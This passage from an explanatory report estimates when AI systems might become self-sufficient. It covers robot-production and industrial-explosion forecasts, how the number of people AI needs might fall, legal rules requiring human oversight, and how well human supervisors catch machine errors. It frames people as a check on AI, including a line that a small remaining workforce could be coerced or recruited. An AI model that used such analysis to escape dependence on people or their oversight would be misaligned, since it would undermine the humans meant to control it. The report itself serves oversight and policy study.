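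**Bodies or minds.** Cotra thinks robots lack good minds, while Lee thinks they also lack good bodies, especially hands. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, sides with Cotra. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery with remote-controlled machines. People who have lost a hand farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A competent mind can evidently do a lot with a poor hand. But companies used remote arms only where a person couldn't go. Binder attributes this to the cost of the human operator, which AI would remove. Slowness and repair costs may also have limited their use, and AI would not necessarily remove those.

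**Repair.** Lee thinks engineers may need an entirely different technology to build robots that heal as a cut finger does. He compares robots with aeroplanes, which outdo birds in some respects but can't land on a branch. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo draws the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because people build and use planes even though planes can't repair themselves as birds do. But planes have human mechanics to repair them. Without people, a self-sufficient AI population would need robots that could repair other robots faster than they wore out.

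Cotra asked Lee whether he would trust an exponential trend if robot bodies became as good as human ones and production doubled each year. Lee agreed that production and costs follow predictable curves once growth has started, but said repairability does not. He compared it with Waymo's self-driving software, which handled 99% of cases about ten years ago, when nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Once a prototype can do everything a person can, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to build 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

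*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report by Denain and Rivière (2026), estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this projection, because the starting number is tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than for work. They also consider a scenario in which useful robots create enormous demand at the end of 2027. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The current world supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that with that demand, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030,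 and plausibly 5–10 million.

At ten million robots a year, making the first 100 million would take a decade, which fits Lee's range. If output doubled every year from that level, it would take three or four years. Cotra thinks millions of robot bodies could be enough to sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size. By her estimate, factories could produce enough robots soon after 2030, if a good enough robot had been developed by then.

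**Leftover tasks.** Lee expects specialised machines to leave people with small, scattered tasks that remain essential even as companies expand production. Binder accepts that some tasks may be hard to automate but doubts that they would hold back growth for long. If people had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran out. He expects AI to learn the last tasks by then.

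Binder's answer is about growth, and in it Binder partly concedes Lee's point about dependence. An economy that grew 20-fold in this way would employ as many people as before and still stop without them.

**Deployment.** Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles could delay adoption by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary skills. AI companies and chip designers already automate their own work as fast as they can, and AI companies could buy suppliers that moved too slowly. Earlier AI systems would also be running much of the chain by then, so installing the latest generation would be quick. Lee replies that Waymo has working cars but will take years to build enough of them and get approval to use them. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* makes the same argument in general terms, separating what a model can do from the products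 people build with it, the early adoption of those products, and the slower reorganisation of work around them.

Cotra's estimate seems most plausible for AI laboratories and chip designers, and least plausible for mines and power grids. An AI company could buy a utility, but it would still have to wait for permits and build power lines. A five-year delay at one essential stage would delay self-sufficiency by five years, however quickly the other stages moved.

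Cotra doesn't think anyone can assign a very low probability to AI inventing self-copying machines that would make fabs and mechanics unnecessary. She and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than top scientists could discover such technology, and evidence from existing systems can't settle the question. If this possibility accounts for much of Cotra's forecast, slow progress in robotics should reduce her confidence only a little.

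### The industrial explosion

Once robots can make robots, their number can grow exponentially. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion and divides it into AI-directed human labour, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

AI would first direct people through phones or wearable sensors. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three guesses:

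| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

Multiplying the factors gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The middle factor looks the most doubtful. Top firms may do well partly because they own better machines or serve richer customers, and AI advice can't give every firm those advantages. If that factor were 1.5, the result would be 6. Either way, this stage would increase the number of people doing physical work, while AI supplied more and more of the knowledge.

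Human output eventually reaches a limit, and robots take over. Forethought estimates how long the number of robots would take to double with today's physical technology, assuming plentiful AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies. Its first method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Factories without human staff could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four. Forethought thinks these gains would outweigh the delays of building complex factories, and estimates a doubling time of about a year or less.

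The second method estimates how long a robot would take to earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and twice as productively would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the current price applies only if the manufacturer can use existing factories. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, at a huge extra cost, so Forethought raises the estimate to one or two years. It then halves that estimate, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up part of a robot's price.

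Both methods assume that a robot can do whatever a human worker does, which Lee doubts. Forethought also gives inconsistent results. The main text suggests a doubling time of around a year, but the appendix concludes with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Growth could then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Based on the history of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. The nine doublings would take just over five years and multiply the number of robots by 512. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Forethought points to living things for an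 upper limit on the growth rate. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and nanotechnology might make it possible for machines to multiply that fast.

Binder reaches a similar starting rate from better data. He uses the US government's 2017 tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to estimate how fast an economy could grow if it made its own robot workers. He calculates that it would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no one to staff them. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

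These rates describe an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder thinks total output would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation would take about four. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. He expects the boom to draw more people into factories at first. His calculation assumes that AGI exists, so it can't show when production would stop needing people. But if he is right, an enormous robot workforce would follow soon after capable robots.

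Kokotajlo expects an even faster change. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he gave 2029 as his median date for AGI and said he expected superintelligent systems to create a robot economy within months of turning to the physical world. The systems would buy or convert car factories, because cars and robots use similar parts, and at first pay millions of people to work in special economic zones. He puts the upper limit on the robot economy's growth at a doubling every few weeks, or possibly every few hours, because grass and algae can double that fast with little more than sunlight and water.

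Grass shows that such growth is physically possible, but not that anyone could soon design a machine that does the same. Past conversions also suggest that "months" is an optimistic estimate for converting more than the first few plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert one plant in Louisville to electric vehicles, according to Denain and Rivière. They calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. But their figures assume ordinary managers and workers and leave out robots that help build robots, so they can't rule out Kokotajlo's scenario, which depends on how much faster a superintelligence could organise the work.

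### When automation can pay for itself

All this growth requires investment, and some of the money comes from people's wages, through pensions and other savings. Automation could therefore undermine its own funding if it reduced wages too quickly. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study when this dependence ends. They define breakaway as the point at which saving from the income of physical capital and "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that do people's work, can pay to maintain the automated system and extend it to new tasks:

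breakaway surplus = saving from machine income − cost of continuing automation

Breakaway occurs when the surplus is zero or more. In an invented example, an economy produces 200. The owners of machines and AI receive 80 and save a quarter of it, or 20. Workers receive 120 and save 5%, or 6. Continuing automation costs 24, so the economy can afford it only with the workers' savings, and the surplus is 20 − 24 = −4. Some years later, output has fallen to 195, but the owners receive 110 and save 27.5. Continuing automation now costs 25, so the surplus is 27.5 − 25 = +2.5.

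In this example, automation became self-financing even though output fell, because more of the income went to the owners. Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model. They also find that wages need not fall before automation becomes self-financing. Adding artificial labour raises total wages if firms can't easily substitute it for people, and lowers them if they can.

The workers in the example still earn 85 for tasks that machines can't do, so breakaway can happen while production depends completely on people. Conversely, an almost fully automated economy might still need the savings of its few remaining workers. After breakaway, people would no longer matter as a source of finance, but a strike could still stop the fabs. The model contains no data on any actual economy and gives no dates, so it adds a condition to watch for rather than a forecast.

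### How the number of necessary people might fall

Cotra thinks milestones that come before full self-sufficiency may matter more for policy. One is the point at which AI needs only 1,000 people, who would be easier to coerce or recruit than the tens of millions she guesses it needs today. If the number is now 30 million and halves at a steady rate, it would reach 1,000 after about 15 halvings (log₂(30,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 14.9).

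| Halvings | People needed | Years at one halving a year | Years at two a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | about 940,000 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 29,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 15 | about 920 | 15 | 7.5 |

The starting number hardly affects the result. Starting from 60 million people would add only one halving. The rate of halving matters far more, and nobody has measured it. Steady halving never reaches zero, and going from 1,000 people to one would take another ten halvings, about two-thirds as long as getting down to 1,000.

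The number of people needed is unlikely to decline smoothly, because a job needs a person until machines can do all of its essential tasks. In Edhan and Hellman's model, if machines can do a share β of all tasks and a job has τ essential tasks spread at random, the chance that the job still needs a person is 1 − β^τ. With ten essential tasks per job, 99.9% of jobs still need a person when machines can do half of all tasks, 65% when they can do 90%, and 10% when they can do 99%. The number of people needed would therefore hardly change for years and then fall steeply. Companies could make the fall come sooner by combining the remaining tasks into fewer jobs, but this is difficult when the tasks are far apart, such as in a Chilean mine and on a telephone pole in Ohio.

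The number of people needed might also rise first. Forethought and Binder expect a period in which more people do physical work, and an AI industry that doubles in size while halving the labour per chip needs as many people as before. A general-purpose robot that could do thousands of different jobs might then replace most of these workers within a few years. If AI invented self-copying machines, the number could drop from millions to zero without a long period at around 1,000.

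Cotra asks how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. Payrolls would be a poor guide to the answer, because a company may employ people who are useful but not essential. The number of people AI needs could therefore fall sharply while employment stayed the same.

### What would change the forecasts

Over the next two or three years, Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies build and how good they are. Cotra would like graphs of how fast robot hands improve and how fast factories produce humanoids. Google DeepMind has shown general-purpose robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, and she would move her forecast later if that technology stagnated.

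Lee cares more about the price and repair of humanoid robots than about how good their hands are. He would conclude that he had been wrong if factories produced large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids, even ones with poor hands. He treats humanoids as the early warning. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would infer that specialised machines still needed people beside them. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the chain as a warning.

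Humanoid sales figures could mislead both of them while most of the robots go to researchers and marketing departments. Repeat orders from factories would be stronger evidence, as would records of how long a robot works between repairs. Denain and Rivière expect the supply of precision reducers to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Much faster growth would suggest that manufacturers were preparing for millions of robots.

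A company could test adequacy in AI research on a small scale by leaving one research programme entirely to agents for three months, giving a similar programme to people, and comparing the results. Continued progress by the agents would support Cotra's schedule. If they got stuck, the company would learn which human contributions they lacked.

The most useful evidence would be the map that Cotra asks for. It would show how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, which tasks people and robots each do at TSMC and in the power plants, and how the number of people changes over time. Nobody seems to have published one. The data visualisation group Globaïa sorts the AI supply chain into ten levels, from quartz and rare earths through chemicals, lithography machines and chips to AI services, which could serve as the map's outline. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure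 Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines whether the United States will have enough skilled workers, such as electricians, pipefitters and welders, to build its data centres until 2030. It covers one stage of the supply chain in one country, and the number of workers needed for expansion may be far larger than the number AI would need to survive.

Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, said that the chips and energy that support AI are hard to separate from the rest of the economy, which would complicate any such count. TSMC also makes chips for phones, and a power plant supplies homes as well as data centres. Counting everyone in these industries would give too high a number, but counting only the staff of AI companies and their direct suppliers would miss the people who make the polishing pads. A researcher could start with one data centre and the fab that supplies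 it, and estimate how many people at each stage could stay away, and for how long, before the computers stopped.

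## Existing rules that require a person

Staffing rules reserve certain work for people even if a machine or a customer could do it. New Jersey, for example, has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949. Decision rules let a machine do the work but give a person a say in what it decides. A railway with a staffing rule of two people per train needs twice as many crews to run twice as many trains, but a company that must have a person review every decision can double its decisions without hiring anyone if the reviewer spends half as long on each.

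Some of the rules described here protect passengers, job holders, borrowers and soldiers, and others protect the workers who bargained for the rules. Nobody wrote them to keep AI dependent on people, but they give some idea of how long a legal requirement can keep a person in a role after a machine could take it over.

### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The most detailed decision rule is in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

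- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produced
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The safe state matters for systems that can't just shut down. If an overseer stops the software that distributes power across a grid, for example, the grid needs to keep running on its last settings or under manual control.

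Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve a system's decisions before they take effect. The grid software could keep rerouting power without approval, provided that someone could understand and override it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the law requires both a switch and a person who is prepared to use it. How prepared that person must be depends on the case, because the overseer's abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate".

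The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

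The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep each system's logs for at least six months in most cases. If they have reason to think a system has become dangerous, they must suspend it and alert the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

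Article 26 does not set a number of overseers and lets deployers organise their own staff, so a company could assign one trained person to a single system or to fifty. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the duties also fall unevenly on developers and deployers, because the developer must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias even though they work for the deployer.

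National authorities check most of this, but the EU's AI Office supervises many of the systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as published by the Future of Life Institute, allows the office's officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to comply. An inspector could establish that an overseer exists, has had training and has a working stop button. Experiments on human supervisors address the harder question of whether the overseer would notice when to press it.

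### Why the AI Act's oversight duties don't apply yet

Companies were due to start following the rules for the listed high-risk uses on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, companies have until 2 August 2028. According to the law's recitals, the rules were delayed because technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up supervisory bodies, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

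The delay has a lasting effect because the high-risk rules don't automatically apply to older systems. If a private grid operator installs a system in November 2027, the operator and the developer have to meet the new requirements only if the design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. A company can keep an old system outside Article 14 by leaving its design largely unchanged, although AI software tends to become outdated quickly without updates. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

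The Omnibus also softened a general duty to train staff. Companies must still take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the use of competent overseers.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Data protection authorities and courts enforce the right.

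Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, and they consider Article 14 of the AI Act a different kind of requirement. If a bank uses software to decide on loans, the usual reading of Article 22 requires an employee to take a real part in any refusal unless an exception applies. Article 14 allows the software to refuse by default if a trained overseer could reverse the decision. The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, so a European bank may eventually have to satisfy both articles.

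In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. A bank therefore can't be sure of avoiding Article 22 by buying a score from another firm and having a clerk act on it, because the clerk's signature doesn't prove that a person made the decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions that affect a particular person, such as a loan applicant, so it doesn't cover the choice of deposition time in a fab.

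### Firing by software in California

California made a similar rule for dismissals when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, on September 30 (California Employment Law Report, 2026). Laws from that session take effect on January 1, 2027 unless they set another date (California Employment Law Report, 2026: *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk*).

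An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the software. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that an employer may not discipline or fire a worker based solely on an automated system. If the system was the primary basis, the employer must provide a human review, a notice and access to data. The reviewer must "review and corroborate" the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

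If a warehouse system recommends firing a packer because she scans too few parcels, a manager who reads her score and clicks "confirm" has reviewed the recommendation. Corroborating it presumably takes other evidence, such as word from a supervisor who knows whether her scanner was broken that week. Much of the checking will start with the packer, who can ask for the data behind the decision. An employer might also claim that the software was only one of several influences, and there will probably be disputes over whether it was the "primary" one.

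Trade unions were the law's main defenders. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, complained in a statement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office that there were "absolutely no restrictions" on how employers could use AI to discipline and fire people. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office called the law the first of its kind in the nation.

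This was the second attempt, after Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools, and to restrictions he found too broad. The version he signed concentrates on discipline and dismissal. Supporters got human review into law by narrowing the decisions it applied to. Nobody yet knows what it will cost employers.

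SB 947 would also apply to AI companies based in California, because they are employers. A company that let software choose which engineer to dismiss for poor performance would have to involve a person. But it could still give all of that engineer's work to a coding agent, because SB 947 would not require a human to keep doing the work.

### Human control of weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

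This rule doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, though people often describe it as a human-in-the-loop rule. A commander might exercise the judgement it requires by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and what kinds of target it may attack. That resembles what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control.

The directive's strongest check is that senior defence officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces can use them. Some defensive systems that people supervise are exempt, such as those that must intercept incoming missiles too quickly for anyone to approve each launch. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. All these reviewers belong to the department seeking the weapon, and it can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

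In November 2024, the leaders of the two largest powers in AI, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment with no inspections, penalties or definition of human control.

The missing definition could matter because a president with ten minutes to choose would still make the decision even if AI software had filtered the satellite warnings, estimated the size of the attack and recommended a response. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further, committing the US to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision. Outsiders can't easily verify either promise because governments keep their launch procedures secret.

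### Two people on a train

In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued a rule, effective that June, requiring at least two crew members on most American trains. The rule allows exceptions, mainly for smaller railways and some existing one-person operations. A railway that wants to start a new one-person operation has to assess the risks and ask the FRA for approval.

Rail unions had fought for such a rule for years. They often pointed to the 2013 accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, where an oil train that a lone engineer had parked for the night rolled into the town and killed 47 people. The railways replied that nobody had shown two-person crews to be safer, and that automatic braking systems now prevented many accidents. Several railways challenged the rule in court.

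The FRA proposed a crew rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 because it saw too little evidence to support the rule, and adopted a new one in 2024. Both reversals came after a change of president. Because the requirement is an agency regulation, not an act of Congress, a later administration could try to withdraw it, although it would have to justify the decision.

At first the rule cost the large railways little, because their union contracts already required two people on most trains. The larger cost is the money they could otherwise save by dropping the second person, which grows as automation makes that person less useful.

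An older staffing rule better illustrates how such requirements can end. Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the boiler. Diesel locomotives have no such boiler, but from 1937 a national agreement between railways and unions kept firemen on many of them. The unions argued that a second person keeping lookout made trains safer. The railways called the practice featherbedding, or paying people for unnecessary work. The agreement protected the job for about a quarter of a century, until a federal arbitration board in 1963 let the railways eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, largely by not replacing people who left.

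### Cranes on the East Coast

Dockworkers wrote their staffing rule into a contract. In October 2024 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and automation was one of the main disputes. The six-year contract they ratified in February 2025 raises wages by about 62% and bars fully automated equipment, meaning machines that work without human interaction. It also limits how employers can introduce partly automated machines.

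The two sides settled all the terms together, so the wage increase doesn't measure the cost of the automation limits alone. The limits may also make ports slower or more expensive for customers, but terminals differ so much in traffic, land and labour that this effect is hard to isolate.

The union and the employers enforce the contract themselves through their grievance procedures. The union won the contract's protections because it could strike. Ships could not unload without its members, so employers had a reason to promise that they would keep relying on them in part. Unlike a law, the contract expires on a fixed date, in September 2030. If partly automated cranes have made employers less dependent on the union by then, it will have less leverage to renew the promise.

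### The second pilot

European rules require at least two pilots on commercial jets. Manufacturers have explored whether one pilot could stay at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, with both present for take-off and landing. A long flight that now carries three pilots might then need only two.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a review of the idea, which was published in 2025. The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with existing cockpits, it was as safe as having two pilots on duty. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and nobody would cross-check what they did. A colleague who had just woken up might take several minutes to become fully alert. EASA put the change aside and turned to cockpit technology that could help two pilots.

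Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association, had campaigned hard against the change. The review required the companies that wanted fewer pilots to prove that safety would not suffer, which gave the unions a stronger argument than their interest in keeping jobs. Companies could later remove the second pilot if a better cockpit passed the same test.

Aviation has already removed one crew member from the cockpit, the flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems on many airliners. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that new airliners could fly safely with two pilots, and manufacturers soon stopped designing large passenger jets with a seat for an engineer.

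### Petrol attendants

New Jersey banned self-service at gas stations in 1949, citing fire safety. The ban also suited established station owners, who were losing customers to a cheaper self-service rival. The state's supreme court upheld it in 1951. Decades of self-service elsewhere have since undermined the safety argument, but the ban was still in force in 2025.

Customers are now the strongest supporters of New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of the state's residents preferred to have someone else pump their petrol. Supporters of a repeal bill that year estimated that self-service would save drivers about 15 cents a gallon, but this evidently didn't persuade many people. By then the station owners' association had switched to supporting repeal, partly because its members couldn't find enough attendants to fill the jobs the law required.

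Oregon had a similar ban from 1951. It first allowed self-service in rural areas, where attendants were hardest to justify, and then across the state in August 2023. Stations that offer self-service in the more populous counties must still provide attended pumps.

### How the two kinds of rule compare

These staffing rules survived for different reasons. The second pilot stayed because nobody could show that flying without one was equally safe, and the port contract survived because the union can stop trade. New Jersey's attendants have less bargaining power than pilots or port workers, but their customers like the service and pay for it a few cents at a time. Chip buyers who had to pay for unnecessary engineers would not get a service they enjoy in return.

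| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do or be able to do | Who checks | Position at the latest date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision rules** | | | | |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Understand, override and stop it | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Will apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with serious effects on someone | Take a real part in the decision, or reconsider it | Data protection authorities and courts | Has applied since 2018 |
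| California's SB 947 | Software is the sole or primary basis for discipline or firing | Review and corroborate the decision | Workers can request the data | Signed in September 2026 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | A weapon can select and attack targets by itself | Exercise "appropriate" judgement over the use of force | Senior defence officials | Revised in January 2023 |
| US–China statement | A decision to use nuclear weapons | Keep control of the decision | Nobody outside the two governments | Affirmed in November 2024 |
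| **Staffing rules** | | | | |
| US train crews | Most train journeys | Serve in a crew of at least two | Federal Railroad Administration | Took effect in June 2024, then faced court challenges |
| East Coast ports | Use of new cargo equipment | Work with the equipment, which may not be fully automated | Union and employers | Contract runs until September 2030 |
| European cockpits | Commercial jet flights | Fly as one of at least two pilots | Aviation authorities | EASA set aside a relaxation in 2025 |
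| New Jersey petrol | Retail petrol sales | Pump the petrol | State authorities | In force in 2025 |

Staffing rules are easier to check, because an inspector can count the people in a locomotive cab but can't tell from a signature whether a manager thought about a dismissal. But a second crew member may have little to do, and no staffing rule in the table guarantees that the person can overrule a machine. Pilots come closest to having both roles, since they fly the aircraft and can disconnect its autopilot.

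### Chip making and AI development

No law identified here specifically requires a person to approve decisions in chip production or AI research, or reserves that work for people. The evidence comes mainly from EU law, with some from California, so it doesn't rule out such laws in Taiwan, South Korea, China or elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a person in chip production. Chip making isn't among its listed high-risk uses, but software that adjusts a deposition time could still count as high-risk if it were a safety component of a regulated product. The Future of Life Institute's text of the Omnibus excludes AI that companies use solely for performance optimisation, automation or quality control unrelated to safety, which describes most recipe software. The exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger people's health and safety, so it might not cover software controlling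 toxic gases.

Even then, Article 14 would probably not apply directly. Chip-making equipment generally counts as machinery, and the Omnibus moved machinery into a group of products to which most of the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, don't apply directly. The European Parliament and Council expect the separate laws on those products to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course", so a future machinery rule could require human oversight in fabs, at least where safety is at stake.

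The AI Act would require a human overseer if an employer used AI to evaluate the performance of the engineer who approves recipe changes, or to assign her tasks according to her behaviour, because the Act classes those uses as high-risk. It would not require one for the software that changed the deposition time, which is not in a high-risk category.

Data centres and power grids get more attention because a serious failure there could endanger many people. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* classes safety components of digital infrastructure and electricity supply as high-risk. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the route to that classification "narrow" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

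The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples to accompany draft guidelines. AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but AI that predicts the load on a network is not. In the power grid, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that forecasts demand is not.

In one of the Commission's examples, a system that predicts power cuts and warns the control room is not high-risk, partly because it only gives the human operator more options and doesn't act by itself. The operator's presence therefore helps exempt the software from the requirement for a trained operator with the authority to override it. This is reasonable if she would run the grid safely without the warnings, but less reassuring if she stops looking for trouble herself after some years of accurate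 warnings.

The AI Act's oversight rules cover AI research less than they cover the grid. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Neither duty requires a person to approve a training run or an agent's change to the code.

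California has also chosen outside scrutiny over mandatory approval. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks. An assessor might find a fault the developer missed, but that is different from having a person approve each step of development.

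Ordinary safety and licensing laws require people in parts of the AI production chain. Many American states reserve most electrical installation, including much of the wiring in a new data centre, for licensed electricians or people working under them. Legislators wrote these laws expecting all workers to be human. A company with a capable wiring robot might need the law changed before the robot could work unsupervised, or it might need only one licensed electrician to supervise fifty robots.

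## How well human supervisors catch machine errors

The electrician who supervises fifty wiring robots might hold the right licence and have a working stop button, and still overlook the one robot that crosses two wires. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a supervisor has to meet to reduce a system's risks:

- **Causal power.** The supervisor can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
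- **Epistemic access.** The supervisor knows enough to see that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it.
- **Self-control.** The supervisor can decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted person may not be able to do.
- **Fitting intentions.** The supervisor wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their due.

A fab engineer who approves changes to deposition times could fail any of these. If the proposal reaches her after the wafers have gone through the machine, she has no causal power. If her screen shows a green tick but no measurements, she lacks epistemic access. She may no longer be able to concentrate at four in the morning, after 300 harmless proposals. And if her bonus depends on how many wafers are finished, she may not want to find a problem.

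According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for an outcome, and an effective supervisor also wants to do the job properly. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the system. A stop button may be enough for supervising a factory robot, while someone who checks university admissions needs to be able to recognize unfair treatment.

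The conditions help explain why a supervisor fails, but not how often. Measuring that takes more than a single figure for the errors she catches.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Suppose software proposes 10,000 recipe changes, 10 of which would ruin wafers. An engineer reviews them all, catching 60% of the bad changes and wrongly flagging 2% of the sound ones. She stops six bad changes and lets four through. She also flags about 200 of the 9,990 sound changes, so about 97% of her 206 alarms are false, even though she judged 98% of the sound changes correctly.

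Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar, separates two things that affect these numbers. One is how well she can tell bad changes from sound ones. The other is how suspicious she has to be before she raises an alarm. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound outputs flagged)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the engineer, d′ is 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. If she keeps this ability and only becomes more or less suspicious, the standard form of the theory predicts these results:

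| How readily she flags a change | Errors caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly certain | 3 | 20 |
| As in the example | 6 | 200 |
| At the slightest doubt | 9 | about 1,500 |

If a manager tells her to be more careful, she will mostly move down the table, catching more errors but also raising more false alarms. To catch more errors without more false alarms, she needs a higher d′, which requires better information, more skill or more time.

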